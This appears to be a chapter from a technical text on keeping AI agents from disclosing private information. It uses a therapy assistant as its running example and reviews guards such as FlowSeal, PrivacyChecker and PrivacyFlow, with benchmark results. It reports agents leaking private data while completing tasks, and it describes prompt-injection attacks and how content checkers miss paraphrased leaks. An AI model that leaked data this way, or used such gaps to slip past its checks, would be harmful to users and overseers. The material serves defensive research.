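Suppose one assistant never writes, and another writes only when the patient is not at the park. On an evening when he is at the park, neither assistant writes, but the second one's silence reveals where he is. Inspecting that evening alone cannot distinguish the two assistants.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009) turned this observation into a general theory in *Hyperproperties*. They model a system as the set *T* of all its possible runs, called traces. A *trace property* is a set *P* of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if every one of its runs is in that set, or *T* ⊆ *P*. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property because each run, taken alone, either breaks the rule or does not. The kind of access control that Anderson's reference monitor enforces is also a trace property, because the monitor can compare each attempt with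 its table without considering other possible runs.

A *hyperproperty* is a set **H** of acceptable systems, where each system is represented as a set of runs. A system whose set of runs is *T* satisfies the hyperproperty if *T* ∈ **H**. Noninterference is a hyperproperty but not a trace property, because whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs the system could have produced. Clarkson and Schneider found the same for every information-flow policy they examined, but they do not claim to have proved it for all such policies, because there is no agreed definition of an information-flow policy.

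Some hyperproperties need more than two runs to expose a violation. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a system that splits a secret into *k* shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. Each run may output one share, but the system must not output all *k* across its runs. An assistant could break a similar rule over several conversations. It might tell the sister on Monday that her brother walks beside water when he is upset, on Tuesday that he never takes the bus, and on Wednesday that he is upset. She may then be able to work out where he is on Wednesday, though no single message would be enough.

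A guard that receives only the proposed action therefore has only half of the comparison. To determine whether tonight's silence discloses the location, it must also establish what the assistant would have done if the patient had stayed at home. In principle, it could run the agent again with a different location and compare the results. Clarkson and Schneider generalize a similar technique for ordinary programs, in which a verifier combines a program with a copy of itself so that a property of two runs becomes a property of one run of the combined program.

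Repeating the run is harder with a language model. The tester has to change the location everywhere it has left a trace, including in the patient's message and any notes the agent has made since. The model may also give different answers to identical inputs, so one difference between two runs proves little.

If the guard cannot make the comparison, it has to block every message that might depend on the location. This protects the secret only if the guard also blocks these messages when the patient is at home, and it causes many false blocks. The sister would get no evening message, even though a message sent every evening regardless of the patient's location would not have revealed it.

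Noninterference is also too strict to apply to every recipient. A useful emergency call must depend on the patient's location, so it violates the equation when the dispatcher is the recipient. The guard can instead require noninterference only for recipients who are not allowed to learn the location under the norms.

Adding a guard can create a disclosure where there was none, because a guard removes some of an agent's possible actions. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit *h*, with nothing determining which of the three it outputs. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever *h* is, so the system satisfies a weaker policy, that the *possible* outputs must not depend on the secret. If the system is restricted to always output *h*, which it could already do, it leaks the secret completely. Removing runs can therefore make a system violate this policy,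 although it can never make a system violate a trace property.

The weaker policy is also flawed, because it can reveal partial information about the secret, *h*. Suppose the unrestricted system makes each of its three choices with probability 1/3. It then outputs 1 with probability 2/3 if *h* is 1, but only 1/3 if *h* is 0. An observer who considered both values of *h* equally likely should, after seeing a 1, raise her probability that *h* is 1 from 1/2 to 2/3.

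### Measuring a change in belief

This suggests defining disclosure by what happens to the recipient's beliefs. Before she observes anything, the sister assigns some probability to her brother being at the park, which is her *prior*. After an observation *o* she should hold a new one, her *posterior*, given by Bayes' rule:

*P*(park | *o*) = *P*(*o* | park) · *P*(park) / *P*(*o*)

Suppose her prior is 10%. She has noticed that the evening message usually doesn't arrive when he is at the park and usually does when he isn't. A bad connection or a long session causes the exceptions.

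| What she observes | Probability if he is at the park | Probability if he is not | Her posterior that he is at the park |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% |
| A message | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2% |

Silence raises the probability that he is at the park from 10% to 50%. The message also discloses something, because when it arrives she can be almost certain that he is not there.

The same silence affects other people differently. A friend who already thought it 50% likely that he was there would go to 90%, while an acquaintance who started at 1% would reach only about 8%. What stays the same is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the silence if he is at the park divided by its probability if he is not. Here it is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and each person's odds rise by that factor:

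posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Somebody still has to decide how large a change counts as disclosure, and the answer depends on how the change is measured. Under a limit on the posterior, such as "nobody may become more than 80% sure", the silence would count as disclosure because of the friend but not because of the sister. Telling the location to someone who is standing next to the patient and already certain of it would also count. To avoid such false alarms, Staab and colleagues have their system estimate what each recipient already knows and count only what is new.

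Limiting the likelihood ratio doesn't require guessing anyone's prior, because the ratio depends only on the assistant's policy. Computing it still requires the same comparison between runs as noninterference. If the ratio is exactly 1 for every observation and every pair of secrets, nobody's beliefs change, and probabilistic noninterference holds.

Averages are riskier because a low average can include a complete disclosure. Suppose that on one evening in a thousand, chosen at random, the assistant sends the sister her brother's exact location, and on all other evenings it sends nothing. The average leak per evening is only a thousandth of the secret, even though she learns all of it on that one evening.

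Testing for belief change catches disclosures that a word search misses, since a paraphrase or a well-timed silence can shift the probability the sister assigns as much as a plain statement can. It also explains why a phrase that is harmless to one reader can be revealing to another. Staab and colleagues found that the phrase "medical hardship" revealed too much when the recipient was a hospital's debt collector, who could compare it with clinical records. An ordinary creditor would have learned much less from it.

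The definitions now give different results for several actions:

| Action | Sends the words | Depends on the location | Changes the recipient's belief | Fits the norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the ambulance service where he is | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tell his manager, who can already see him in the park | yes | yes | no | no |
| Stay silent towards his sister only when he is at the park | no | yes | yes | no |
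| Tell his sister every evening that he is at the park | yes | no | only if she believes it | unclear |

Only the last column is about right and wrong. On every other test, the emergency call counts as disclosing the location, even though the patient needs the call. A workable constraint therefore has to combine norms that determine who the assistant must keep the location from with a test of dependence or belief to apply to those people.

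### Inferences that nobody can rule out

In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. The cryptographers Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proved that no useful release can meet this standard. A rule that nothing the assistant's operator releases should help anyone learn anything about a patient would be simpler, but it would rule out useful releases for the same reason.

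The argument depends on what the recipient may already know. A release is useful only if it contains something the recipient could not have predicted. For any such release, there is some hint that reveals a secret when combined with the release but is useless without it. In a well-known example, someone knows that a certain woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Once a statistical office publishes the average, that person can calculate the woman's height, even if the office has never measured her.

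The hint can be worthless on its own, as a small example shows. Ten places in the town are numbered from 0 to 9, and the park is 7. A clinic is about to publish how many patients used the assistant last month. The last digit of that figure could be any digit, and it turns out to be 4. Somebody who knows both numbers adds them and gives the sister the last digit of the sum, which is 1. Before publication, she learns nothing from this, since every place is still equally likely. After publication, she subtracts 4 from 1, counting backwards past 0 to 9, and gets 7, the park. The full proof also covers releases that are only partly unpredictable.

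The sister is unlikely to be given such a hint, but ordinary knowledge can have the same effect. If a clinic publishes the finding that patients who stop answering messages in the evening are often in crisis, anyone whose brother has stopped answering can draw a conclusion about him, even if he has never used the clinic. Suppressing the finding would protect him, but it would also keep everyone else from learning it.

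*Differential privacy*, which Dwork and others developed partly in response, makes a narrower promise: a release will be almost the same whether or not it includes any one person's data. Let *M* be a randomized procedure that turns a database into a published result, and let *D* and *D*′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set *S* of results,

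*P*(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε · *P*(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*).

This limits a likelihood ratio. A person who knows every other record can change her odds that the patient's record is in the database by a factor of at most *e*^ε. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.105, so a prior of 10% could rise to at most about 10.9%. The sister's missing message had a ratio of 9, which corresponds to an ε of about 2.2.

A common way to achieve this for a count is to add random noise. One patient's record changes the count by at most 1, so adding or subtracting a random amount that averages about 10 is enough for ε = 0.1. This noise hardly matters if the clinic is reporting on 4,000 patients. Repeated releases weaken the guarantee because their ε values add up. After 30 such releases, the bound on the ratio is *e*³, or about 20.

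Differential privacy does not prevent the conclusion about the brother who stopped answering, since the clinic's finding would have been much the same without him. It only ensures that taking part adds little to his risk of harm. It is also unsuitable for a message about one person. If the assistant's call had to be almost equally likely to name any location, the dispatcher would not know where to send the ambulance.

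Differential privacy may also be a poor fit when the recipient watches actions rather than published figures. In *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, Richter and Kusner (2026) consider an organization that observes the auditor examining it. The auditor's behaviour might show the organization that an insider has reported it. Richter and Kusner argue that existing differential privacy mechanisms do not directly address this threat. A manager who notices that a patient's assistant has started making calls is in a similar position to the organization.

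### When a refusal gives the answer away

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, showed that a guard's refusal to answer a question about protected data can reveal as much as an answer. They studied databases that answer questions about groups while keeping individual values secret. The guard in these databases, called an auditor, examines each question and refuses it if the answer, together with earlier answers, would expose somebody's value.

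Suppose a database holds three secret numbers, and somebody has asked for the largest of the three and received the answer 9. She now asks for the largest of the first two. There are two possibilities:

- One of the first two is 9. The answer would be 9, which leaves the third number free to be anything up to 9, so the auditor answers.
- Neither of them is 9. The answer would be some smaller number, which would show that the third number is 9, so the auditor refuses.

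The auditor refuses only when the third number is 9, so a refusal discloses this protected value to anyone who knows the auditor's rule.

Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives two further examples. In one, the sum of three numbers is 15, and the auditor refuses to give the largest. Giving the largest would expose somebody only if all three were equal, so the refusal reveals that each number is 5. In the other, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and learning one to within 1 counts as exposure. The auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two, which means that both are very close to 0 or both are very close to 100. It then answers that the second and third add up to 50. The second number therefore can't be close to 100, so the first two are between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50. An auditor that recorded its answers but not its refusals would not detect these disclosures.

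The remedy is to decide whether to refuse without looking at the secret. Kenthapadi and colleagues call an auditor *simulatable* if someone who had only the questions and the earlier answers could work out whether it will refuse. That person then learns nothing new from a refusal. In the first example, the auditor would consider every set of three numbers whose maximum is 9. For some of these sets, the answer to the second question would expose the third number, so the auditor refuses whatever the actual numbers are.

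This protection blocks some harmless answers. If the 9 is equally likely to be in any of the three places, two refusals in three are unnecessary. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead has the auditor work out what each refusal would reveal and account for that in later decisions.

Suppose an employer asks the therapy assistant whether one of its patients has been diagnosed with depression. The assistant's developers have told it never to reveal a diagnosis, so it answers "no" when there is none and doesn't reply when there is one. If the employer knows this and initially thought a diagnosis was 20% likely, getting no reply raises that estimate to 100%. Yet every message the assistant sends obeys the rule, because it never states that anybody has a diagnosis.

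A simulatable assistant would look only at who is asking and what the question is about. When an employer asks about a diagnosis, it would refuse before consulting the patient's record, so the employer's estimate would stay at 20%.

The refusal has to be uniform in other respects. If the assistant takes two seconds longer when there is a record to look up, the delay discloses the diagnosis. If it answered "no" in March and refuses in June, the change also discloses it. If it replies "I cannot discuss my patients' diagnoses" only about its patients, the reply discloses that the person is in therapy, so the assistant would have to give the same reply about anyone.

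Redacted text raises the same problem. Staab and colleagues instruct their system to omit a field entirely when masking it would itself be revealing, since a line reading "Diagnosis: [removed]" shows that there was a diagnosis. Omitting the line is safe only if the assistant also omits it for patients who have no diagnosis.

A guard that looks up the patient's location to decide whether a message discloses it can make the auditor's mistake. Suppose the agent proposes the usual evening message, "He's having a quiet night", and the guard allows it when he is at home but blocks it when he is at the park. The sister can then infer the guard's decision, which depends on his location, from whether the message arrives. The guard could avoid this by deciding in advance that she receives either no message about his evening or a fixed one.

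The same remedy cannot work for the duty to report danger, because whether the assistant calls for help has to depend on whether the patient is in danger. Anyone who knows it has called therefore learns something about the patient. The dispatcher is supposed to learn this, but a colleague who sees the ambulance arrive at the park might learn it too.

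## Detecting disclosure in a proposed action

Suppose the patient is at the park and his sister, who still must not find out where he is, expects him for dinner. The assistant proposes to send her this message:

> He'll be late for dinner. He took some bread for the ducks.

She would know at once where he is, even though the message doesn't name the park, because the two of them used to feed the ducks there as children. He once told the assistant this. A good guard would block the message's second sentence and allow the first. It would also let the assistant tell an ambulance service which park he is in.

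Researchers have tried four ways of detecting a disclosure before an agent sends a message. A guard can search the text for patterns, have a model list what the message would tell each recipient and judge whether that is acceptable, track which data the message came from, or simulate what the recipient could infer. These methods can give different verdicts on the same message.

### Pattern matching

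A pattern matcher is a word search that can also look for formats, such as street addresses or coordinates. It finds nothing in the message to the sister, so it lets the message through. But it would stop the call to the ambulance service, which has to name the park, unless someone had written an exception for that recipient.

Searching a proposed action for listed strings or patterns works well for secrets with a fixed form. In a pilot study, Staab and colleagues gave OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, 39 series of office and household tasks. In one task, the agent summarized a router manual for an outside client and included an internal default password. A guard with a list of passwords could have caught this. In another, the agent sent out care instructions for the user's house plants and added that one of the plants was worth about $5,500. A guard that blocked every message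 containing a price would catch this, but it would also block every invoice.

Most of the leaks resembled the second example, and Staab and colleagues conclude that simple keyword filters typically cannot detect them. The agent leaked something in 87 of 240 steps. In 67 of those steps it also did what the user asked, so a user who checked only whether the task had succeeded would not have noticed the leak.

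Some guards compare the meanings of the secret and the message instead of their characters, by converting each into a list of numbers and measuring how close the lists are. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, argue that this fails on short or restructured texts, where the distance is a poor measure of how much the text reveals. The sentence about the ducks, for example, is short and has almost nothing in common with a record of the patient's location.

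### Listing and judging each flow

A language model can identify private information and still disclose it. In *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a model classified private information as sensitive 98.0% of the time when asked directly. When it had a task to complete, it leaked such information in 33.1% of cases, even though its prompt told it to be discreet. The reasoning that preceded the leaks rarely mentioned privacy and dealt almost entirely with completing the task.

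Their remedy, PrivacyChecker, makes the model consider privacy explicitly before it acts. A single prompt asks for two things:

1. List every flow of information that the action involves, giving the five parameters of contextual integrity for each.
2. Decide for each flow whether it is appropriate, answering "yes" or "no" with a brief reason. The final message must leave out or generalize anything that received a "no".

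An optional third part adds written guidelines, such as rules drawn from American health-privacy law.

For the message to the sister, the model might list two flows, one about when the patient will be home and one about what he took with him. Both look like ordinary family news, so the model would probably answer "yes" to both. If it also listed "where he is now", it would probably answer "no" and remove the mention of the ducks. The verdict depends on whether the first step describes the message's second sentence as information about where he is.

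Wang and colleagues tested the method on *PrivacyLens* (2024), a benchmark of 493 cases. Each case describes a situation and the steps that a GPT-4 agent has already taken, such as reading e-mails. The model under test writes only the last action, usually a reply, which counts as a leak if it contains a sensitive item. *PrivacyLens* covers general American privacy norms, and its results may be distorted because another model took the earlier steps.

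The table compares PrivacyChecker with the prompt that asks for discretion, for five of the eight models:

| Model | Leaks with the discreet prompt | Leaks with PrivacyChecker | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.08% | 7.30% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 33.06% | 8.32% | 75% |
| GPT-4.5 | 29.41% | 9.55% | 68% |
| o1 | 27.24% | 11.63% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 39.76% | 24.20% | 39% |

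The paper claims a reduction of over 75% across diverse models, but only DeepSeek-R1 clearly achieved that. Helpfulness fell slightly for all eight models. GPT-4o's score, for example, went from 2.69 to 2.45 on a scale from 0 to 3.

DeepSeek-R1 still leaked in 36 cases. In 18 of them, it had listed the flow but wrongly judged it acceptable. In 11, it had correctly judged the flow unacceptable but included the information anyway. It had missed the flow in only three, and the remaining four had other causes, including unstable verdicts from the scoring model. The 11 cases are the easiest to fix, because a separate guard could block the message without relying on the agent to follow its own verdict.

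The list seems to matter more than those three cases suggest. In another experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o the correct flows from the benchmark, and its leak rate fell from 8.32% to 4.26%. A correct list may help even a model that would have found the flow itself, because the list describes the flow in terms that make it look sensitive.

Agents leak more when they have to find the information themselves. Wang and colleagues turned 150 of the cases into live tasks in which OpenAI's o3 model searched real accounts on Gmail and Notion, a service for shared notes. Without PrivacyChecker, the model's leak rate rose from 17.4% in the prepared version to 26.3%. Failed and repeated searches filled its context with irrelevant material, and it sometimes found the confidential document but not the public one it needed. PrivacyChecker kept the leak rate between 5.3% and 8.7%, depending on the setting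 and where the researchers placed it. On 36 harder cases with a third tool, the rate was 16.7%.

### Labels that follow the data

A guard that uses provenance labels checks a message by the data it was derived from, so it does not need to interpret the message's content. Each piece of data carries a label recording who may receive it, and anything derived from the data inherits the label.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual scheme, which gives each item two labels. A confidentiality label marks it as public or secret, or lists its permitted readers. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, which matters because an e-mail from a stranger may contain instructions meant to redirect the agent.

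With lists of readers, the rule for derived data is simple. Let *R*(*x*) be the set of people who may receive *x*. If a message *m* draws on the items *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, then

*R*(*m*) = *R*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*x*ₖ).

The set *R*(*m*) consists of the recipients who may receive every piece of data used to produce *m*. The agent may send *m* to a recipient *r* if *r* is in *R*(*m*) or if a declassification step approves sending *m* to *r*.

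Suppose the patient's dinner plans have the readers {patient, sister} and his conversations with the assistant have the readers {patient, dispatcher}. The message to the sister draws on both, so only the patient, who is in both sets, may receive it. The guard can block the message using these sets alone, without interpreting its content.

It would also block nearly everything else. A tracker can record which field an ordinary program copies from a table, but nobody can reliably tell which parts of a language model's context influenced a sentence it writes. A cautious tracker therefore gives the sentence the labels of everything the model has read. Once the assistant has read the patient's first message, it can no longer send his sister even "Today's session is over". This spread of restrictive labels is known as *label creep*.

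One remedy is to keep the data away from the model that plans the agent's actions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a system that can store the result of a tool call in a variable with its own label. The planning model can then tell the agent to send the variable's contents without seeing them itself, and the guard checks the label. In AgentDojo, a set of tests in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads, FIDES completed a wide range of tasks securely with a modest loss of usefulness.

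CaMeL, another such design, has the planning model write its plan in a restricted version of Python, while a second model, which has no access to tools, processes the untrusted data. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks where the data in the call came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that even restricted Python has features that make a plan hard to analyse in advance, which prevents strong guarantees about where information will flow.

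Both designs mainly defend against hidden instructions, and hiding data from the assistant suits some tasks better than others. An assistant can forward a sealed report without reading it, but it has to read a distressed patient's message to answer him, and that message can then influence everything it writes.

FIDES also guarantees only *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy covers secrets that the agent copies into a message or uses to compute its contents, but not what a recipient learns from whether a message arrives.

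### FlowSeal

Shim and colleagues' FlowSeal system lets the agent read the data and relies on declassification to limit label creep. Before the agent starts, somebody registers each sensitive record with its owner, its text and the people who may receive it. Software can do part of this registration using contact lists and document permissions.

The system then works in two layers. In the first, the agent gets a prompt explaining the rules and four functions, with which it can, for instance, list the protected records or ask their owner for consent. The agent may ignore all of this. The second layer is ordinary code that intercepts every tool call:

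1. If the call reads data, the code lets it run and notes which protected records appear in the result.
2. If the call sends or writes something, the code extracts the content and the destination.
3. It allows the call if the owner trusts the destination and blocks it if the destination is on a list of untrusted ones.
4. For any other destination, it checks whether there are protected records that this recipient may not have. If so, it passes those records and the proposed text to a separate language model, the *content checker*, which answers only "safe" or "blocked".

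Shim and colleagues describe the policy with three levels, ⊥ ⊑ agent ⊑ ⊤. Protected records have the label ⊤, outside destinations have ⊥, and the agent's working memory is in between until it reads a protected record, which raises it to ⊤. Writing ℓ for the label, content *c* may go to destination *d* only if

ℓ(*c*) ⊑ ℓ(*d*)  or  declassify(*c*, *d*) = SAFE.

The confidentiality theorem states that no run of the agent can send content derived from a protected record to an outside destination unless the content checker wrongly returns "safe". This follows because every outgoing call passes through the rule. Once the agent has read a protected record, whatever it writes inherits a label above ⊥, so the first condition fails for any outside destination. Only the content checker can then release the text.

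FlowSeal relies heavily on the exception because it treats all registered records as read from the start. Every message to an unfamiliar recipient therefore goes to the content checker unless that person may already have all the records. The theorem shows that an agent cannot avoid the checker, however badly someone has confused the agent, but it does not bound how often the checker is wrong.

An experiment with the checker disabled shows how much depends on it. The leak rates are for one kind of attack, and the last column gives the share of harmless tasks the agent completed.

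| Content checker | Protected items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The middle row shows label creep. With the labels alone, the agent could not complete any harmless task, because every recipient was unfamiliar and the data owners ignored all requests for consent. The row also reports leaks, although by the theorem there should have been none, since a checker that always blocks can never wrongly answer "safe". Either the model that scored the runs recorded leaks that did not happen, or some information left by a route that the theorem does not cover.

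FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items across eight kinds of attack. Five prompt-based defences leaked between 13.3% and 89.9% of the items when attacks disguised a request for private data as ordinary shared work. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, while one of the five prompt-based defences completed 75.9% and the other four completed between 25.1% and 60.7%.

But none of those harmless tasks required protected data. Shim and colleagues also ran a test in which the recipient had a legitimate need for the information and the owner agreed whenever the agent asked. FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the items, while four prompt-based defences delivered between 61.0% and 85.6%. The researchers attributed this to the agent asking for consent less often. This would be a serious fault in a therapy assistant, because an emergency call discloses protected data to a recipient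 who legitimately needs it. The developers would have to name the emergency service beforehand as a permitted recipient of the location, so that the call would not depend on anyone's consent.

The theorem also covers only registered records. In one failure, the agent released a health detail that nobody had registered. A patient tells his therapist new things in almost every message, and something would have to register each one before the assistant next writes to anyone.

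The content checker might let the message about the ducks through, because it would receive the record of the patient's location and the proposed text but not what the sister remembers about the park. Strict labels would have stopped the message, so the declassification step that makes the system usable could also release the secret. Shim and colleagues report that the checker's main weakness is paraphrase, and that it sometimes blocks harmless messages that mention a protected record.

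### Simulating what the recipient could infer

PrivacyFlow, the system that Staab and colleagues propose, considers what each recipient already knows. It works on the agent's plan before any message goes out, in five phases:

0. *Triage* rates the sensitivity of each item on a four-step scale, from public information to sensitive facts about other people. It also looks for information that would move from one setting to another, such as from a family to a public post.
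1. *Planning* divides the task into steps and extracts the smallest piece of data that each step needs. It records where each piece came from and why somebody collected it, and writes a profile of what each recipient already knows.
2. *Inference simulation* combines what a recipient would receive with that profile and asks whether anything new and sensitive follows.
3. *Flow analysis* checks every flow, including the inferences from the previous phase, against the norms of the setting the data came from.
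4. *The verdict* weighs the remaining risk against the usefulness of the action. The plan can go ahead, go back for revision, stop, or wait for an answer from the user.

For the message to the sister, the planning phase could record that she and her brother fed the ducks in the park. The simulation would then combine this memory with the bread to infer that he is at the park, so the revised message would say only that he will be late for dinner. This is the only one of the four methods designed to connect the bread with the memory.

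It can do so only because the patient once mentioned the ducks. Otherwise, the profile would lack the necessary fact and the simulation would find nothing. The system may also fail to use relevant knowledge that it has. In one failed case, PrivacyFlow allowed a message containing technical specifications for a home's telecom closet. The recipient could deduce from them that the user was running a commercial-grade server in breach of a lease.

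Staab and colleagues examined 200 steps in which PrivacyFlow, running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, leaked information. In 101 of them, the planner included more detail than the task required, such as a full street address when the recipient only needed to confirm a postcode. In 62, the system misjudged how sensitive the information was or what the recipient was entitled to know. Only 23 involved an inference or a detail that became revealing in the recipient's setting.

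PrivacyFlow is also not a guard in the strict sense, because nothing stops the agent carrying out the plan from sending more data than it should. The agent receives the plan only as guidance, with a list of the data it may send. Staab and colleagues chose this design because agents cope badly with rigid plans when a tool returns something unexpected. In one failure, a plan included an instruction not to mention a software exploit, but also an e-mail subject line containing the exploit's codename. Under Anderson's standard for a reference monitor, a further check would have to examine the finished message.

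### How leaks compound over several steps

Most privacy tests score a single action, but an assistant takes many actions. PrivacyBench, the benchmark that Staab and colleagues built for PrivacyFlow, contains 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences of four to eight tasks each. In every sequence, an agent works for one user with e-mail, a calendar, notes and a social-media account, and new messages and events arrive between tasks. The agent has to find the information it needs among other material, some of it sensitive.

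In one sequence, a driver's insurer asks for his total mileage in October. The log with the answer also records his regular visits to a cancer clinic. The agent has to work out from the situation what is private, because it never sees the allow-sets, which record who may know each fact. The designers checked that every task can be completed without a leak.

Six agents without special protection avoided leaks in 68.1% to 89.5% of steps. But they completed only 13.0% to 52.9% of sequences without a leak, because a sequence fails if any step leaks. If leaks in different steps were independent, an agent that avoids leaks in a fraction *p* of steps would complete a sequence of *n* steps without a leak with probability *pⁿ*. The average sequence has 5.96 steps, so the table compares *p*^5.96 with the reported sequence rates.

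| Model | Steps without a leak | Sequences, predicted | Sequences, reported | Steps with PrivacyFlow | Sequences, predicted | Sequences, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.5% | 51.6% | 52.9% | 95.0% | 73.7% | 75.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.2% | 47.3% | 51.6% | 96.6% | 81.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 33.9% | 38.3% | 95.1% | 74.1% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 33.9% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 66.6% | 68.8% |
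| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.5% | 11.4% | 14.6% | 94.0% | 69.2% | 69.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 68.1% | 10.1% | 13.0% | 90.7% | 55.9% | 58.8% |

The simple calculation is always too low, but it comes within 4.4 percentage points of the true figure every time. Leaks probably cluster somewhat, with several in a difficult sequence and none in another. The variation in length also raises the true figure a little. But most of the gap between the step rates and the sequence rates comes from multiplying the step rate across the steps in a sequence.

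By the same arithmetic, an assistant that runs for months needs a very low leak rate. If each message had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking protected data, the assistant would have only about a 37% chance of sending 1,000 messages without a leak.

PrivacyFlow raised the share of sequences without a leak by 22 to 55 percentage points. Simply telling the agent to preserve privacy changed the step rate by at most 3.2 points in the three models that Staab and colleagues tried, and made Gemini 3.8 Flash worse. The results compare all of PrivacyFlow with an unprotected agent, so they do not show how much simulating inferences contributes. Much of the gain may come from planning and triage, which happen before the simulation and decide which data the agent considers sending.

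Protection made some agents considerably less useful. DeepSeek V3.2's average task-completion score fell from 0.902 to 0.716, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 0.970 to 0.942. For GPT-5.4, the share of sequences that were both free of leaks and fully completed fell from 26.8% to 19.2%. The agent often sent a message that revealed nothing it shouldn't but left out something the recipient needed.

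PrivacyFlow also slows the agent down. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, a sequence took about 1,589 seconds on average, compared with 406 seconds without PrivacyFlow. That is roughly four and a half minutes per task, which is tolerable for a routine e-mail but far too long for calling an ambulance.

### How model judges affect the numbers

Language models judged what counted as a leak in nearly all of these experiments, and researchers who checked those judgments found many errors. When Staab and colleagues ran PrivacyFlow on the *PrivacyLens* cases, the judge reported leaks in 91. On closer inspection, only 47 were failures by the agent. Nine were highly ambiguous, and the rest came from errors in the test cases or by the judge. If the evaluator that scored PrivacyChecker was wrong as often, the difference between its 7.30% on one model and 8.32% on another means little.

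Gemini 3 Flash was the judge on PrivacyBench. Models from the same family wrote the test cases, and two of the six agents also belong to that family. A second review of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 292 failed steps under PrivacyFlow found 92 in which the user or the earlier context had arguably authorized the disclosure. Counting these as passes would raise the model's share of clean sequences from 75.1% to 82.4%. Staab and colleagues say they verified outputs by hand but that biases may remain.

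DeepSeek-R1 was the judge in the FlowSeal evaluation. When Shim and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with two other judges, the leak rates changed by less than two percentage points. The result is therefore not due to one unusual judge, though all three could make the same errors.

Both rechecks described above examined only the messages that a judge had flagged, so they could lower the leak count but could not add leaks the judge had missed. For example, a judge given the patient's location but not his sister's memories would have scored the message about the ducks as containing no leak.

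A defence can change the form of a leak without preventing it. PrivacyChecker has the agent generalize sensitive details, and FlowSeal has it rewrite a blocked message until the message passes the checker. Either could turn a plain disclosure into a paraphrase, which a judge is more likely to miss, and the measured improvement would then overstate the reduction in leaks. In a small live test with Gmail and Notion, Shim and colleagues found that leaks fell from 34.7% of items with PrivacyChecker to none with FlowSeal. But they counted a leak only if the sensitive fact appeared word for word, so the test could not detect paraphrases. To find out how many such leaks remain, people who know what the recipient knows would have to read a random sample of the messages that passed.

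### What each method needs, catches and misses

| Method | Needs | Message about the ducks | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | a list of secrets or formats | passes | passwords, numbers, exact names | paraphrases and hints |
| Listing and judging flows | a capable model and some idea of the norms | probably passes | stated facts that do not suit the recipient | flows it does not list or misjudges |
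| Provenance labels | registered data, permitted recipients and control of every tool call | blocked by the labels, but a declassifier may release it | anything derived from registered data, whatever the wording | unregistered data and the declassifier's errors |
| Simulating inferences | the above norms, a profile of each recipient and several minutes | stopped if the profile mentions the ducks | hints that a recipient can combine with what she knows | knowledge missing from the profile |

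These methods could be combined. Labels are the quickest way to let the ambulance call through, because the dispatcher is already permitted to receive the location and the check doesn't require a model. A pattern matcher could then stop passwords and addresses from being sent to anyone else. Messages that the labels restrict could go to a declassifier that sees both the protected records and a profile of the recipient, which might help it understand the reference to the ducks. The declassifier would need its own tests, and because most of an assistant's messages are harmless, even a low rate of false blocks would stop many of them.

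All four methods examine an action the agent is about to take, so they miss anything disclosed by inaction, such as when the assistant sends the sister nothing one evening. The timing of an action can also disclose information. Staab and colleagues describe an agent that edits a calendar entry immediately after reading a confidential e-mail, which could let an observer guess what the e-mail said. PrivacyBench does not test for disclosure through timing. Detecting it would take the same comparison between runs that noninterference requires.

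## Blocking, repairing, asking, and the duty to warn

A guard that finds a fault in a proposed action does not have to block it. It could, for example, cut the sentence about the ducks from the message to the patient's sister and send the rest. The best response depends on what is wrong with the action and what will happen if the agent does nothing.

### The possible responses

| Response | Suits cases where | Main risk |
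|---|---|---|
| Let the action run | it satisfies the constraint | a false pass |
| Block it | no version would be acceptable and waiting harms nobody | an urgent task stays undone |
| Request another proposal | the aim is acceptable but the means are not | a bad proposal gets through on a later attempt |
| Remove or blur data | only a detail is at fault | the rest still reveals the secret, or the recipient lacks something she needs |
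| Ask the user | the user knows the missing fact or has the authority to decide | he agrees without reading, or is in no state to decide |
| Call another person | the stakes are high and the rules do not settle the case | nobody answers in time |

Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these responses. A blocked agent can try another approach, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software goes back to asking the user about each action. Anthropic designed the judge never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. Users who want to take such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

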